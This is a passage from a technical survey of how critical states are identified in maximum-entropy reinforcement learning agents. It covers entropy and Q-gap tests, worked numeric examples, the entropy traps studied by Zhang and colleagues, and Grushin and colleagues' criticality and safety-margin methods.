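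Potential shaping doesn't affect the search for critical states. It raises or lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change. So an outsider who knows α can work out how much each choice matters to an exactly soft-optimal agent without learning its reward function.

Identifying the reward itself requires a second agent. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents share a reward function but have different discount factors, or face sufficiently different environments, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn the condition on the environments into a practical matrix calculation. They also show that no number of agents is enough if part of the state changes independently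 of both the agent and the rest of the state. This applies to many realistic tasks, since weather and stock prices typically change this way.

Some of the investigator's wrong assumptions affect the inferred reward much more than others. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a wrong α only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive constant, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. No other error about a maximum-entropy agent is guaranteed to preserve that ranking. If the discount factor or the model of the environment is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward may favour different behaviour from the true reward. These guarantees don't apply to a standard SAC actor, because it only approximates the assumed Boltzmann distribution.

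Estimation adds further error. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides finite-sample guarantees and treats how errors in the estimated policy carry over to the reward as a central difficulty. The logarithm makes these errors worst for rare actions. If an action has a true probability of 1 in 1,000 but occurs three times in 1,000 visits, its estimated value is too high by 1.1 α.

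Skalse and Abate also note that a maximum-entropy policy may give a higher probability to an action that earns less reward. Suppose moving left earns the car 1 point less than keeping its lane but leads to open road, where the policy's entropy will be 0.1 nats higher at every later step. With γ = 0.99 and α = 1, the extra entropy bonuses are worth 9.9 points, so the car is more than 7,000 times as likely to move left as to keep its lane. The probabilities correctly show a strong preference, but it is mostly a preference for being able to act at random later, and a passenger would be wrong to read it as a judgement about safety or speed.

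### A worked example with three temperatures

Suppose an agent has three actions. In state A the soft Q-values are 5, 1 and 0, so one action is clearly best. In state B they are 3, 2.5 and 2, so the choice matters much less. The table shows the entropy of the Boltzmann distribution at three temperatures, and which states the entropy test marks as critical with a threshold of 0.5 nats.

| α | Entropy in A (nats) | Entropy in B (nats) | Marked as critical |
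|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 0 | 0.04 | A and B |
| 1 | 0.13 | 1.02 | A |
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.10 | neither |

At α = 1, the test works as Huang and colleagues intended. The agent takes its best action 98% of the time in A and 51% of the time in B. At α = 0.1, the half-point advantage in B is five times the temperature, so the agent takes the best action there 99% of the time and B looks critical as well. A small entropy bonus therefore has the same problem as return-only training. At α = 10, even the 4-point advantage in A is less than half the temperature, so the agent takes the best action there only 44% of the time and no state looks critical.

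The threshold of 0.5 separates A from B only if α is between about 0.27 and 1.77. Low entropy therefore means that the differences between actions are large compared with α, so a claim that a state is critical by the entropy test is incomplete without the agent's α.

One might hope that the ranking of states is safer than the threshold. In this example it is, since A has the lower entropy at all three temperatures. But consider a state C with Q-values of 5, 5 and 0. Its entropy is about 0.7 nats at both α = 0.1 and α = 1, because the agent divides its choices between the two good actions. At α = 1 that makes C look more critical than B, and at α = 0.1 less. (The next section takes up states like C, where the stakes are high and the entropy isn't low.)

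The Q-gap test gives 3 for A and 0.5 for B in every row, so a threshold of 1 picks out A each time. But the gap is measured in reward points, so if the designers multiply all rewards by ten, the gaps become 30 and 5, and the same threshold marks both states.

Holding the Q-values fixed also makes the Q-gap test look less sensitive to temperature than it is. In a real agent, soft Q-values include α times the entropy of later steps, as with the open road above, and changing α changes how the agent behaves in those steps. Retraining at another temperature would therefore change the gaps too, though probably less than it would change the entropies in a task where most of the value comes from rewards.

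### What automatic tuning does to a threshold

Huang and colleagues cite a 2017 version of SAC, which did not yet adjust α automatically. Current versions hold only the average entropy at a target, so entropy can still differ between states, as the entropy test requires.

Suppose our three-action agent visits A and B equally often and has a target entropy of 0.5 nats. Automatic tuning then settles at α = 0.74, where the entropy is 0.04 in A and 0.96 in B, so a threshold of 0.5 marks only A as critical. If the designers multiply all rewards by ten, α rises to 7.4 and both entropies stay the same. With automatic tuning, the entropy test therefore avoids the Q-gap test's dependence on reward units.

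The drawback is that each state's entropy now depends on the other states in the task. An agent that meets only states like A will end up with an α of 1.77, and one that meets only states like B will end up with an α of 0.27. Both will have an entropy of 0.5 in those states, so comparing their entropies would not show that the second agent's choices matter far less.

For continuous actions we can work out the relation exactly in a simple case. Suppose that in each state the soft Q-value falls by k(s) times the squared distance from the best steering angle, so that k(s) measures how quickly errors become costly. If we ignore the limits of the steering range, the Boltzmann distribution is a Gaussian with variance α/2k(s), and its entropy is ½ log(πeα/k(s)), where π is here the number 3.14. Multiplying α by ten adds 1.15 nats in every state. Tuning chooses the α at which the average entropy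 equals the target, and substituting that α gives

H(s) − target = ½ × [ average of log k − log k(s) ].

Both α and the reward units cancel out. A state where errors are four times as harmful as is typical for this agent has an entropy 0.69 nats below the target. With the usual target of −1 for a single action dimension, a threshold of −1.69 marks the states at least four times as sensitive as the typical one. A threshold of 0.5 would mark almost all states.

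"Typical" depends on where the agent was trained. Two cars might have the same entropy target, but one trains on quiet motorways and the other in a crowded city centre. In the city, careless steering is dangerous in nearly every state, so tuning raises α until the city car's average entropy matches the motorway car's. At a narrow gap between two vans, entropy may then be below the threshold for the motorway car but above it for the city car, even if a steering error would be equally bad for both. Tuning also averages over stored experience, which includes situations that only earlier, less skilled versions of the agent got into.

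Huang and colleagues chose which states to show people by taking the most critical 10% of those each agent visited, rather than using a fixed cut-off. This works at any α, but it always selects 10% of the states, however dangerous the task is. For comparing agents, it would be better to report gaps in soft Q-values in units that people understand, such as the penalty for a collision.

### An application to climate policy

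Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations*, applied the idea to agents that represent nations or other bodies in a simple model of the world that tracks excess atmospheric carbon, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. Each simulated year, an agent can leave things as they are, halve economic growth, make renewable energy cheaper, or do both. The agents learned with PPO, and the training objective included an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01. Rudd-Jones and colleagues treat the bonus as a requirement because without it a policy can become almost deterministic too early, and nearly every state will then seem critical. They take this claim from Huang and colleagues and didn't test it by training agents without the bonus.

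Their measure is the Q-gap test with the policy's logits in place of the Q-values. Logits are a network's outputs before they are turned into probabilities, and they differ from log-probabilities only by a constant in each state. The relation that O'Donoghue and colleagues derived implies that the largest logit minus the average logit is roughly the gap in plain Q-values divided by α. The measure therefore depends on the temperature, just as entropy does.

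Rudd-Jones and colleagues call any threshold arbitrary, though they suggest one could count states with a logit difference above 0.5 as critical. That threshold would be lenient, because if one of the four actions has a higher logit and the other three are equal, a difference of 0.5 means the agent chooses that action 39% of the time, compared with 25% if it chose at random. The researchers coloured every point along 1,000 sampled runs by its logit difference instead of choosing a cut-off, so readers can see where the difference rises and falls.

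In one simulation, two agents were both rewarded for staying within safe environmental and economic limits. Both had large logit differences near the start, when they had to move away from those limits. One also had large differences at the end, while the other had much smaller ones there but still took the same action consistently. This may be because logit differences have no upper limit. With one favoured action out of four, a difference of 5 already gives that action a probability of 99.6%. The plots use darker colours for smaller differences, so a point with a difference of 5 can look dark beside one with a difference of 10, although the agent is practically deterministic at both. Plotting the full range avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but readers also need the probabilities to tell whether a low value means real indecision.

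For the first agent, the difference was smallest in the middle of the run, when the agent passed close to the economic limit, although one might have expected the choice of action to matter a great deal there because crossing that limit ends the run in failure. Rudd-Jones and colleagues judged the plots by whether they made sense given the agents' rewards and whether the two agents' plots resembled each other, and were fairly satisfied on both counts. But they avoid calling the measure uncertainty because it doesn't quantify uncertainty exactly, and they doubt whether such plots really make a policy more explainable.

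## When a high-stakes state does not show low entropy

The entropy test assumes that an agent acts predictably where its choice matters and randomly where it doesn't. State C in the last section, with soft Q-values of 5, 5 and 0, violates this assumption. The third action is worth 5 points less than the others, but the agent splits its choices between the first two, so its entropy is 0.7 nats, above the threshold of 0.5.

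Entropy and stakes can combine in four ways. "Stakes" here means the difference a choice makes to the rewards, leaving entropy bonuses out.

| | Low entropy | High entropy |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | The vehicle in front brakes hard. The test marks the state, correctly. | A lorry blocks the lane and both neighbouring lanes are free. The test misses the state. |
| Low stakes | One lane earns a point less but leads to open road. The test marks the state, wrongly. | The road is empty. The test leaves the state unmarked, correctly. |

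The entropy test gives a false alarm in the last section's example, where moving left loses the car 1 point but brings later entropy bonuses worth 9.9 points. The car moves left almost every time, with an entropy of about 0.001 nats, although the choice has little effect on reward. *CARL* reverses the test for language-model agents, using high entropy as a sign of a critical state (discussed in a later section). *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that earlier measures of criticality can both miss critical states and flag non-critical ones, and that they give users no way to find out how often this happens.

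The Q-gap test works for state C, where the best action is 1.67 points better than the average one. It can still fail when entropy bonuses cancel a difference in reward.

### A costly choice that looks like indifference

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, built a small problem in which a high-stakes state does not show low entropy. The agent acts twice, each time choosing a number between −1 and 1. From the start state s₀, any number below 0 leads to a state s_g, and any other number leads to s_b. In s_g, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 point, and any other number loses 20. In s_b, every action loses 1 point. The best plan is therefore to choose a number below 0 first and then one between −0.1 and 0.1.

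The entropy temperature α is 1. The soft value of a state is α log Z(s), so without discounting,

V(s_g) = log(0.2 × e¹ + 1.8 × e⁻²⁰) = −0.61

V(s_b) = log(2 × e⁻¹) = −0.31.

(With their discount factor of 0.99, Zhang and colleagues get −0.603 and −0.304.) The losing side, s_b, has the higher soft value. In s_g, the soft-optimal policy spreads its actions evenly over the narrow band, which gives an entropy of −1.61 nats. In s_b, it can use the whole range, which gives 0.69 nats. Going left therefore earns 2 points more but gives up 2.30 nats, which are worth 2.30 points at α = 1. The agent goes right to avoid having to be precise, not to avoid the risk of losing 20 points, since the soft-optimal policy would leave the band only about seven times in a billion.

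Zhang and colleagues don't give the entropy of the exact soft-optimal policy at s₀, but we can derive it from these values. The probability of each half is proportional to exp(V), so the agent goes left with a probability of 0.544/(0.544 + 0.736) = 42.5% and right with 57.5%. Each half has a width of 1, so these figures are also the densities, and the entropy is

H = −0.425 log 0.425 − 0.575 log 0.575 = 0.68 nats.

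The maximum for this range is 0.69, so judging by its entropy, the agent is almost indifferent in the state where its choice determines whether it wins or loses a point.

| | s₀ | s_g | s_b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy (nats) | 0.68 | −1.61 | 0.69 |
| Q-gap from soft Q-values | 0.15 | 18.9 | 0 |
| Q-gap from plain Q-values | 1.0 | 18.9 | 0 |

The entropy test finds s_g but not s₀. The Q-gap test, as Huang and colleagues applied it to SAC, uses soft Q-values, so it also misses s₀ unless the threshold is below 0.15. The losing action even has the higher soft Q-value. Plain Q-values at s₀ are 1 and −1, so the best action is 1 point better than the average and 2 points better than the alternative. A threshold of 0.5 on plain Q-values would therefore find the state.

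The average return under this policy is −0.15, although a return of 1 was possible. If the developers switch off sampling and always execute an action from the more probable half, the agent loses a point every time.

Lowering the temperature α helps in this problem. At α = 0.87 the two sides have equal soft Q-values, so entropy at s₀ is at its maximum. At α = 0.5 the agent goes left 84% of the time, and at α = 0.2 it almost always does. But Zhang and colleagues prove that for any positive α, one can choose a loss in s_b that makes the soft-optimal policy prefer the losing side, even though the other side still has the highest return.

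They also trained real agents on the problem. SAC's mean action at s₀ settled in the middle of the losing half, while PPO, trained without an entropy bonus, learned to go left. SAC's Gaussian made s_g less attractive than the exact calculation suggests, because it shrank to a standard deviation of 0.027 to stay clear of the edges of the band. Its entropy there is about −2.19 nats instead of −1.61. The trained actor's entropy at s₀ is probably lower than 0.68, since it concentrated on one side. In that case, the entropy test might mark s₀ after all, but the agent would be confident in the wrong action.

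### Building the same trap into any task

The toy problem is an instance of a general construction that Zhang and colleagues call an entropic bifurcation extension. The construction starts with any task with continuous actions, any state s in it, and any distribution over the actions in s. It inserts an intermediate state between s and each state that can follow it. In each intermediate state, one range of actions leads to the original next state and another leads to a dead end. The designer chooses the widths of the two ranges and the reward at the dead end.

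These choices control the soft value of each intermediate state. If the range that leads onward is narrow, the value is low because the agent has to give up entropy to get through. A wide or better-rewarded dead end raises the value. Zhang and colleagues prove that one can tune the intermediate states so that the soft-optimal policy in s exactly matches the chosen distribution, even if that distribution favours the worst action. The policy in all other original states stays the same. With suitable rewards, the policy with the highest return also stays the same, because an agent that maximises only reward takes the way through. Doing this to every state at once can make the soft-optimal policy as bad as the worst policy in the original task.

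A state's entropy can therefore take any value, however much depends on the choice there, so no entropy threshold works for all tasks. More training wouldn't help, because the theorem is about the exact soft-optimal policy, with perfect critics and an actor of unlimited flexibility. But the theorem shows only that such tasks exist, and experiments are needed to find out how often real tasks resemble them.

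### Vehicles, quadrotors and a hopping robot

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC, with α fixed at 0.2, and PPO on six simulated control tasks. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle back onto a curved track, flying a quadrotor along a path by setting the speeds of its four rotors, and walking with a four-legged robot. When they simplified the quadrotor so that the agent controlled only total thrust and pitch, SAC learned the task well. SAC did better than PPO at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall, and hopping on one leg.

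To find out why, they trained additional critics alongside the usual ones. Both sets learned from the same stored experience, but the additional critics' targets omitted the entropy term, so those critics estimated plain Q-values. The actor still used only the usual critics' soft Q-values.

Zhang and colleagues then plotted the soft and plain Q-values over the possible actions in single states. When the vehicle is about to leave the track, soft Q-values are high over a broad region because the agent can act randomly in states further off the track, and SAC steers left and keeps going. Plain Q-values are high only in a small region, where the vehicle brakes and steers back. PPO does roughly the same in that state, which gives the plain critics some independent support. For the quadrotor, soft Q-values are highest for actions with too little thrust to stay up, while plain Q-values are highest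 for an action close to PPO's, with more power to the back rotor. Zhang and colleagues picked these states, so the plots show that the mechanism operates but not how many states it affects.

In the hopping robot, the soft values led SAC to lean forward, even though the plain Q-values were lower for leaning than for a more stable pose. The risky lean later led to higher returns. During training, plain Q-values measure how good an action is given the agent's current skills, so leaning gets a low estimate if the agent can't yet recover from it. Plain Q-values are therefore good evidence of the stakes for the agent as it currently acts, but not of the best possible behaviour.

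As a further test, Zhang and colleagues let the actor switch between critics. For each state, their method, SAC-AdaEnt, samples several actions and compares their soft Q-values with their plain Q-values. If the two sets of values are similar, the actor learns from the soft ones as usual. Otherwise, it learns from the plain ones. They made the same change to soft Q-learning (SQL), another maximum-entropy method.

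| Average return | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| SQL | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| SQL-AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

The quadrotor results support their account best, since SAC-AdaEnt roughly halves the loss and its results vary much less. In the vehicle task, results vary so widely that its advantage over automatic tuning could be due to chance. Automatic tuning helps in the vehicle task but hurts in the quadrotor task, as one might expect from a method that sets a single α for all states.

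For explaining an agent, comparing the two critics is more useful than the training method. The states where they disagree about the best action are exactly those in which entropy bonuses have outweighed rewards. But SAC-AdaEnt's similarity measure, the cosine of the angle between the critics' lists of action values, is a poor way to find these states. If the soft values of two actions are −100 and −101 and the plain values are −101 and −100, the rankings are opposite, but the cosine is 0.99995 because all the values are large negative numbers. Subtracting each list's average first would fix this. Zhang and colleagues also warn that comparing values across the whole range of actions is unrealistic when there are many action dimensions.

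### Keeping reward and entropy apart

*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) uses "entropy cost" for the entropy term in the actor's loss and "entropy reward" for the entropy bonuses in the critics' targets. Only the entropy reward makes soft Q-values differ from plain ones.

They show its effect with a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end and loses 0.05 points per step until it ends the episode by reaching the right end. Only actions above 0.8 move it to the right. At first the agent chooses actions almost uniformly, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. With α = 0.2, this earns a bonus of 0.14 points per step, so the agent gains a net 0.09 points for every step it stays away from the goal. With α fixed, SAC hardly learned to finish. Someone reading its soft Q-values one step from the goal would think that finishing is a mistake.

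A simulated two-legged robot being trained to walk behaved similarly. Partway through training, it did the splits and stayed there until the 1,600-step time limit, because sitting on the ground was safe and let it collect entropy bonuses. It took a long time to unlearn this, even after automatic tuning had made the bonuses very small.

The effect can also have the opposite sign. With the usual entropy target of −2 for steering and acceleration, a car's average bonus is negative. At α = 0.2, it subtracts 0.4 points per step, which makes ending the journey look better than it is. In tasks that never end, a constant bonus raises all Q-values equally and does no harm.

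Yu and colleagues removed the entropy reward from SAC and kept only the entropy cost, a variant they call SACLite. On most of their robot tasks, SACLite did as well as SAC or better. For instance, it did much better on two tasks where a robot arm had to push or pick up a box, and about equally well on four standard running and hopping tasks. It also coped slightly better when a trained agent met a new obstacle, so in that test at least, the robustness that people credit to maximum-entropy training didn't need the entropy reward.

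SACLite agents are easier to explain because their critics estimate plain Q-values. In the toy problem at α = 1, an exact version would go left 88% of the time, and its entropy at s₀ would fall from 0.68 to 0.37 nats. The action probabilities would reflect the difference in reward. States like C, with several good actions, would still have high entropy.

Zhan and colleagues keep the entropy reward but give it a critic of its own. One critic, Q_r, estimates future rewards and the other, Q_e, estimates future entropy, so that

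soft Q-value = Q_r + α Q_e.

Separating the critics lets an investigator measure how much of a preference comes from reward and how much from entropy. At s₀ in the toy problem, going left is 2 points better in reward and 2.30 nats worse in entropy. On the simulated humanoid, separating the critics changed the average return from 11,455 to 11,786, which is less than the variation between runs, so it didn't reduce performance there.

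An investigator who receives a finished SAC agent can train a plain critic afterwards. The policy stays frozen, and the critic learns towards the target

y = r + γ Q_plain(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action the agent would take in the next state. If the agent executes its mean action in practice, a′ should be the mean action too.

### Entropy figures that depend on the format of the action

Even where entropy and stakes do correlate, the computed entropy may not describe what the agent does. In the last section's example, the Gaussian has a mean of 5 and the simulator turns every sample into full right lock. Milder cases are easier to overlook. In an example from *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), good actions lie close to the lower limit of −1, and one fitting method produces a Gaussian with a mean of −0.907 and a standard deviation of 0.105. This Gaussian puts 18.8%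 of its probability below −1, and the simulator executes all of those samples as exactly −1.

One option is to compute entropy after clipping. *Adaptive Variance for Changing Sparse-Reward Environments* (2019) gives a formula that adds the discrete entropy of the probability at the two limits to the differential entropy of the part in between. But the two kinds of entropy have different zero points. The formula gives almost exactly 0 for the car at full lock, and a differential entropy of 0 means an even spread over half the range, so the completely predictable car would seem more random than a typical SAC agent. A safer method is to divide the range into, say, 20 equal bins and compute the discrete entropy of the executed actions. Full lock then has an entropy of 0, and uniform steering has an entropy of 3.0 nats.

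Tanh squashing removes the incentive to exceed the limits and, as *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) notes, stops the entropy from growing without bound. But it can also make the entropy low when the agent has not settled on an action. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) reports that agents with Gaussian policies often end up switching between the extreme actions. For example, suppose a squashed Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 before squashing. About 70% of its commands are beyond ±0.96, half of them hard left and half hard right. Because these commands fall in two narrow ranges, the differential entropy is about −3.7 nats, far below the threshold of −1.69 from the last section. The test would therefore indicate a firm decision, even though the agent is choosing between opposite actions at random. Binning helps here as well, since the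 investigator can see both peaks.

As with steering measured in degrees, a change of units can shift the entropy, sometimes by a lot. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, train walking robots with SAC and stretch each squashed action to the range its joint needs. If c is half the width of that range, the log-probability must include −log c for each joint, which adds log c to the entropy. Raffin (2025), in *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator*, found a popular simulator where the declared range was −100 to 100 for each of a robot's 12 joint commands. The correction for that range totals 55 nats across the 12 joints, so two programs can report very different entropies for the same behaviour if only one includes it.

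The shift is the same in every state, so it doesn't change which states have the lowest entropy, but it does make any fixed threshold meaningless across agents. It can also change behaviour, through the effect Yu and colleagues describe. With α fixed at 0.2, 55 nats are worth 11 points for every step an episode lasts.

The KL divergence from uniform behaviour, which is the maximum entropy for the range minus the actual entropy, doesn't depend on units. He, He and colleagues (2026) write SAC's objective in this form in *Generative Actor-Critic with Soft Bridge Policies*. In the toy problem, the divergence is 0.01 nats at s₀ and 2.30 at s_g, whether the action is in degrees or radians. The range must be realistic, though. Raffin found that a trained PPO agent used less than 5% of the declared range, so even careless actions would look precise compared with uniform behaviour over the whole range.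 Sabatini and colleagues take their ranges from the robot's joint limits, which would also work here.

### One Gaussian for several good actions

With continuous steering, the Boltzmann distribution has two humps when a lorry is ahead and both neighbouring lanes are free. If the humps are equally high and don't overlap, its entropy is log 2 (0.69 nats) higher than that of one hump. In the last section, a state where steering errors are four times as harmful as usual had an entropy 0.69 nats below the average. The two effects cancel, so an exact soft-optimal agent would have average entropy in front of the lorry, although small errors there are four times as harmful as usual and driving straight on means a crash.

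SAC's single Gaussian tends to settle on the hump with the highest Q-value, according to *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Policy* (2025). The agent then commits to one lane and its entropy drops, so the entropy test works better than it would for the exact policy. But anyone who looks only at the actor will wrongly conclude that there was only one good option.

The Gaussian can also end up between the humps. *Band-limited Soft Actor Critic Model* (2020) describes SAC agents in a recommendation system that settled on low-value products lying between groups of high-value ones. *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a related algorithm on a problem with good actions towards both ends of the range. The Gaussian stays centred at 0 while its spread shrinks towards zero. Entropy is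 then very low and the state is important, but the policy concentrates on an action that isn't worth taking.

An investigator can detect both cases by checking the actor against the critics. This involves evaluating the Q-value at many points across the action range, counting the separate peaks, and seeing whether the actor's mean is on one of them. A full grid is impossible with many action dimensions, but the investigator can start from random actions and climb from each to the nearest peak.

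Another remedy is a more flexible actor. Huang and colleagues gave their driving agents a mixture of four Gaussians, which can have up to four peaks. Newer generative policies can represent almost any action distribution, but He and colleagues point out that their action probabilities are often unavailable. The investigator then has to estimate entropy from samples.

Squashing also complicates which single action to show people as the agent's choice. *Rethinking Soft Actor-Critic in High-Dimensional Action Spaces* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the action SAC usually executes in tests, tanh(μ), isn't the one with the highest probability density. For μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, tanh(μ) is 0.76 but the density peaks at 0.90. In the paper's tests on a simulated humanoid with 61 action dimensions, executing the peak earned higher rewards in all four tasks. Those results don't make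 the peak the agent's "real" choice, because tanh(μ) is the median of the same distribution, and the peak would move if the designers described the action on a different non-linear scale. An explanation should show the range of likely actions, or at least state which point it uses.

### Critics that have learned too little

Most of these remedies rely on critics, which can be wrong. Huang and colleagues trained one driving agent for 10,000 iterations and another for 3,000. The first crashed once per 700 time steps and the second once per 640. These similar crash rates gave little indication that some of the states the second agent's Q-values marked as most critical were false alarms, where steering made little difference.

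The Q-gap test is especially prone to such errors because its average includes many actions that the agent has hardly ever tried, for which the critics must extrapolate. A plain critic trained on the same stored experience has the same weakness. Similar gaps from several critics trained from different random starting points are mildly reassuring, although the critics may all make the same mistake where data are missing.

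The way a program handles time limits can also cause errors. Simulators usually cut off an episode after a fixed number of steps, and Sabatini and colleagues warn that some programs treat this like a crash and set all future value to zero. For a car that earns 1 point a step with γ = 0.99, the true value is 100. If one step in 1,000 ends in a cut-off treated as a crash, the critics will learn a value of about 91. Sabatini and colleagues avoid this by storing the last state before the reset, so the critics can estimate the value of continuing from there.

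None of these checks replaces testing in the environment, where the investigator forces each action in turn, as described earlier, and compares the average returns with the critics' estimates.

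## Measuring how much a state matters by replacing the agent's actions

If a choice matters, making it badly should reduce the agent's return, and we can measure that reduction in a simulator. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, by Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023), proposed making an agent act at random for a few steps and recording how much return it loses. They developed the method fully in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*. The measurement doesn't use the agent's probabilities or Q-values, so an investigator can use it to check the entropy and Q-gap tests.

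### True criticality

Grushin and colleagues define the true criticality of time t as

c(t, n) = expected return under the policy − expected return with n random actions from time t.

Each random action is drawn uniformly from all available actions, including the one the policy would have chosen. After n steps, the agent follows its policy again. Criticality is measured in the task's own units, so a value of 0.4 in a game means the random actions lower the agent's score by 0.4 points on average, with later points discounted.

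To estimate how much a state matters, the method runs the agent up to time t, saves the state of the simulator, lets the agent continue once, and records its return. It then reloads the saved state many times, each time taking n random actions before letting the agent continue. The estimate is the return of the undisturbed run minus the average return of the disturbed ones.

To save time, they count only the rewards in the next h steps. If rewards are spread evenly over time, this misses a fraction γʰ of the difference, so with γ = 0.99 a horizon of 459 steps misses 1%. They do at least ten disturbed runs and stop once the 95% confidence interval is within ±0.2 points of the estimate.

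One undisturbed run is enough only if repeating it would always give the same result. The definition is written for a policy that outputs the single action the agent considers best, and Grushin and colleagues recommend repeating the undisturbed run only when the environment is random. The run also needs to be repeated when the agent samples its actions. Suppose the agent wins a point half the time from the saved state. A single undisturbed run returns either 0 or 1, while the average is 0.5, so the estimate is off by half a point no matter how many disturbed runs follow. The stopping rule wouldn't reveal this error because it depends only on the spread of the disturbed runs. In their experiments, one type of agent had slightly noisy Q-values while playing, but they still used one undisturbed run because the games were deterministic.

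### How many runs a sampling agent needs

Suppose we do 100 undisturbed and 100 disturbed rollouts, and about 50% succeed in each group. The standard error of each success rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of ±14 percentage points around the measured difference. If the agent succeeds in 50 undisturbed rollouts and 40 disturbed ones, we can't rule out that the random actions had no effect.

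Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many rollouts. An interval of ±5 points takes about 770 rollouts per group, and one of ±1 point takes about 19,200.

The problem gets worse when we search a long episode for its most critical moments. Testing 1,000 states with 100 rollouts per group takes 200,000 rollouts. If the choice of action mattered in none of those states, about 25 of them would still show a loss of more than 14 points by chance, and these are the ones we would pick out. We should therefore test the top-scoring states again with fresh rollouts. (Using the same random numbers in both groups can also reduce the error, as a later section describes.)

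### Cheap proxies and safety margins

True criticality takes too long to compute while an agent is running. Grushin and colleagues therefore relate it to a proxy criticality, a number that is available immediately and tends to rise with true criticality. They tested A3C, which learns action probabilities directly, and APE-X, which is based on DQN. The proxy was the difference between the highest and lowest action log-probabilities for A3C, and between the highest and lowest Q-values for APE-X.

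They trained each kind of agent on two Atari games, the table-tennis game Pong and the shooting game Beamrider. They ran 1,000 episodes for each of the four agents and picked one moment from each episode. They picked half of these moments at random and the other half to cover the range of proxy values evenly. At each moment, they measured true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. Data collection took about a week on one computer.

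The user then chooses a tolerable loss. For each proxy value and each n, the data are used to calculate a bound that about 95% of the measured losses stay below. The safety margin for a proxy value is the largest n for which the bounds for n and every smaller n are within the tolerable loss. While the agent runs, a program only has to compute the proxy and look up the margin in a table.

The proxies predicted true criticality poorly. In Beamrider, many moments with the highest proxy values had a true criticality of about zero. In Pong, A3C's probabilities understated the importance of some situations, although the agent played almost perfectly. A proxy that misses many critical moments leads to high bounds and therefore small safety margins, so the user gets too many warnings rather than false reassurance. On 200 held-out cases per agent, the loss stayed within the bound 93% to 100% of the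 time, depending on the agent and n.

Grushin and colleagues also checked whether the margins shrink before the agent loses its ship in Beamrider. The margins below are for a tolerable loss of 1 unit of reward.

| Agent | Average margin | Margin one step before losing the ship | Ship losses preceded by a proxy value in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 9.2 | 2.5 | 47% |
| APE-X | 4.7 | 2.0 | 22% |

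They summarise the A3C result as 47% of losses falling in the lowest 5% of safety margins, and suggest that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent roughly half of the agent's errors. An uninformative proxy would have given 5%, so the proxy is informative. But they took its value just before the ship was destroyed, when it may be too late to steer away and a human has almost no time to react. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the proxy finds dangerous moments than that supervision would prevent the losses.

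A3C's proxy, the highest value minus the lowest, can't be used for SAC. The log-density of a squashed Gaussian falls without limit towards the ends of the action range, so this difference is infinite in every state. The range of the critics' Q-values or the policy's entropy would work instead. With entropy as the proxy, the procedure tests whether low entropy predicts large losses for this agent.

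Each agent needs its own table, even when its actions are discrete, because the gaps between log-probabilities shrink as α rises. In the state with the lorry on the right, the log-probability proxy is 6 at α = 1 but 1.2 at α = 5. Collecting the data for a sampling agent also requires repeated undisturbed runs, because noise from a single run would raise the bounds and make the margins too small.

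### When the policy is already close to random

For a single random action among a discrete set, the definition reduces to

c(t, 1) = (policy's average of Q) − (average of Q with all actions weighted equally),

where Q is the plain Q-value. If we treat the lorry state's 95, 94 and 89 as plain Q-values, a car that always keeps its lane has a true criticality of 2.33, the same as its Q-gap. A car that samples at α = 1 has 2.05, one at α = 5 has 1.09, and one that chooses uniformly has 0. Moving right is 6 points worse than keeping the lane in every case. The score falls only because the agent's own actions become more like the random ones that replace them.

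A score near zero can therefore mean that the choice doesn't matter, or that the agent chooses no better than chance. Grushin and colleagues noticed the same problem with agents that play badly. Just before such an agent loses its ship, its actions are already causing the loss, so random actions do little extra harm and true criticality is low. They rely on the proxy to stay high in such moments, because the agent has learned from similar situations that the choice is important. The proxy doesn't help with a near-uniform policy, whose log-probabilities are all nearly equal, so the proxy is close to zero too.

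The score can be negative. In Zhang and colleagues' two-step problem, the soft-optimal agent chooses the losing side more often, so its average return is −0.15. If its first action is uniformly random instead, it chooses each side half the time and averages 0. True criticality at the start is therefore −0.15, even though the first action determines whether the agent wins or loses a point.

With n = 2, the score at the start rises to 9.3. Half the disturbed runs reach the state where the agent has to be precise. A random action there misses the narrow band 90% of the time and loses 20 points, so most of this score comes from the second decision. Longer windows make losses easier to detect but make it harder to tell which state caused them.

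Replacing the agent's actions identifies important states that have several good options, which the entropy test misses. In state C, with Q-values of 5, 5 and 0, an agent with α = 1 almost never takes the bad action, whereas a random policy takes it a third of the time, so the score is 1.65.

### Random, worst or best replacement actions

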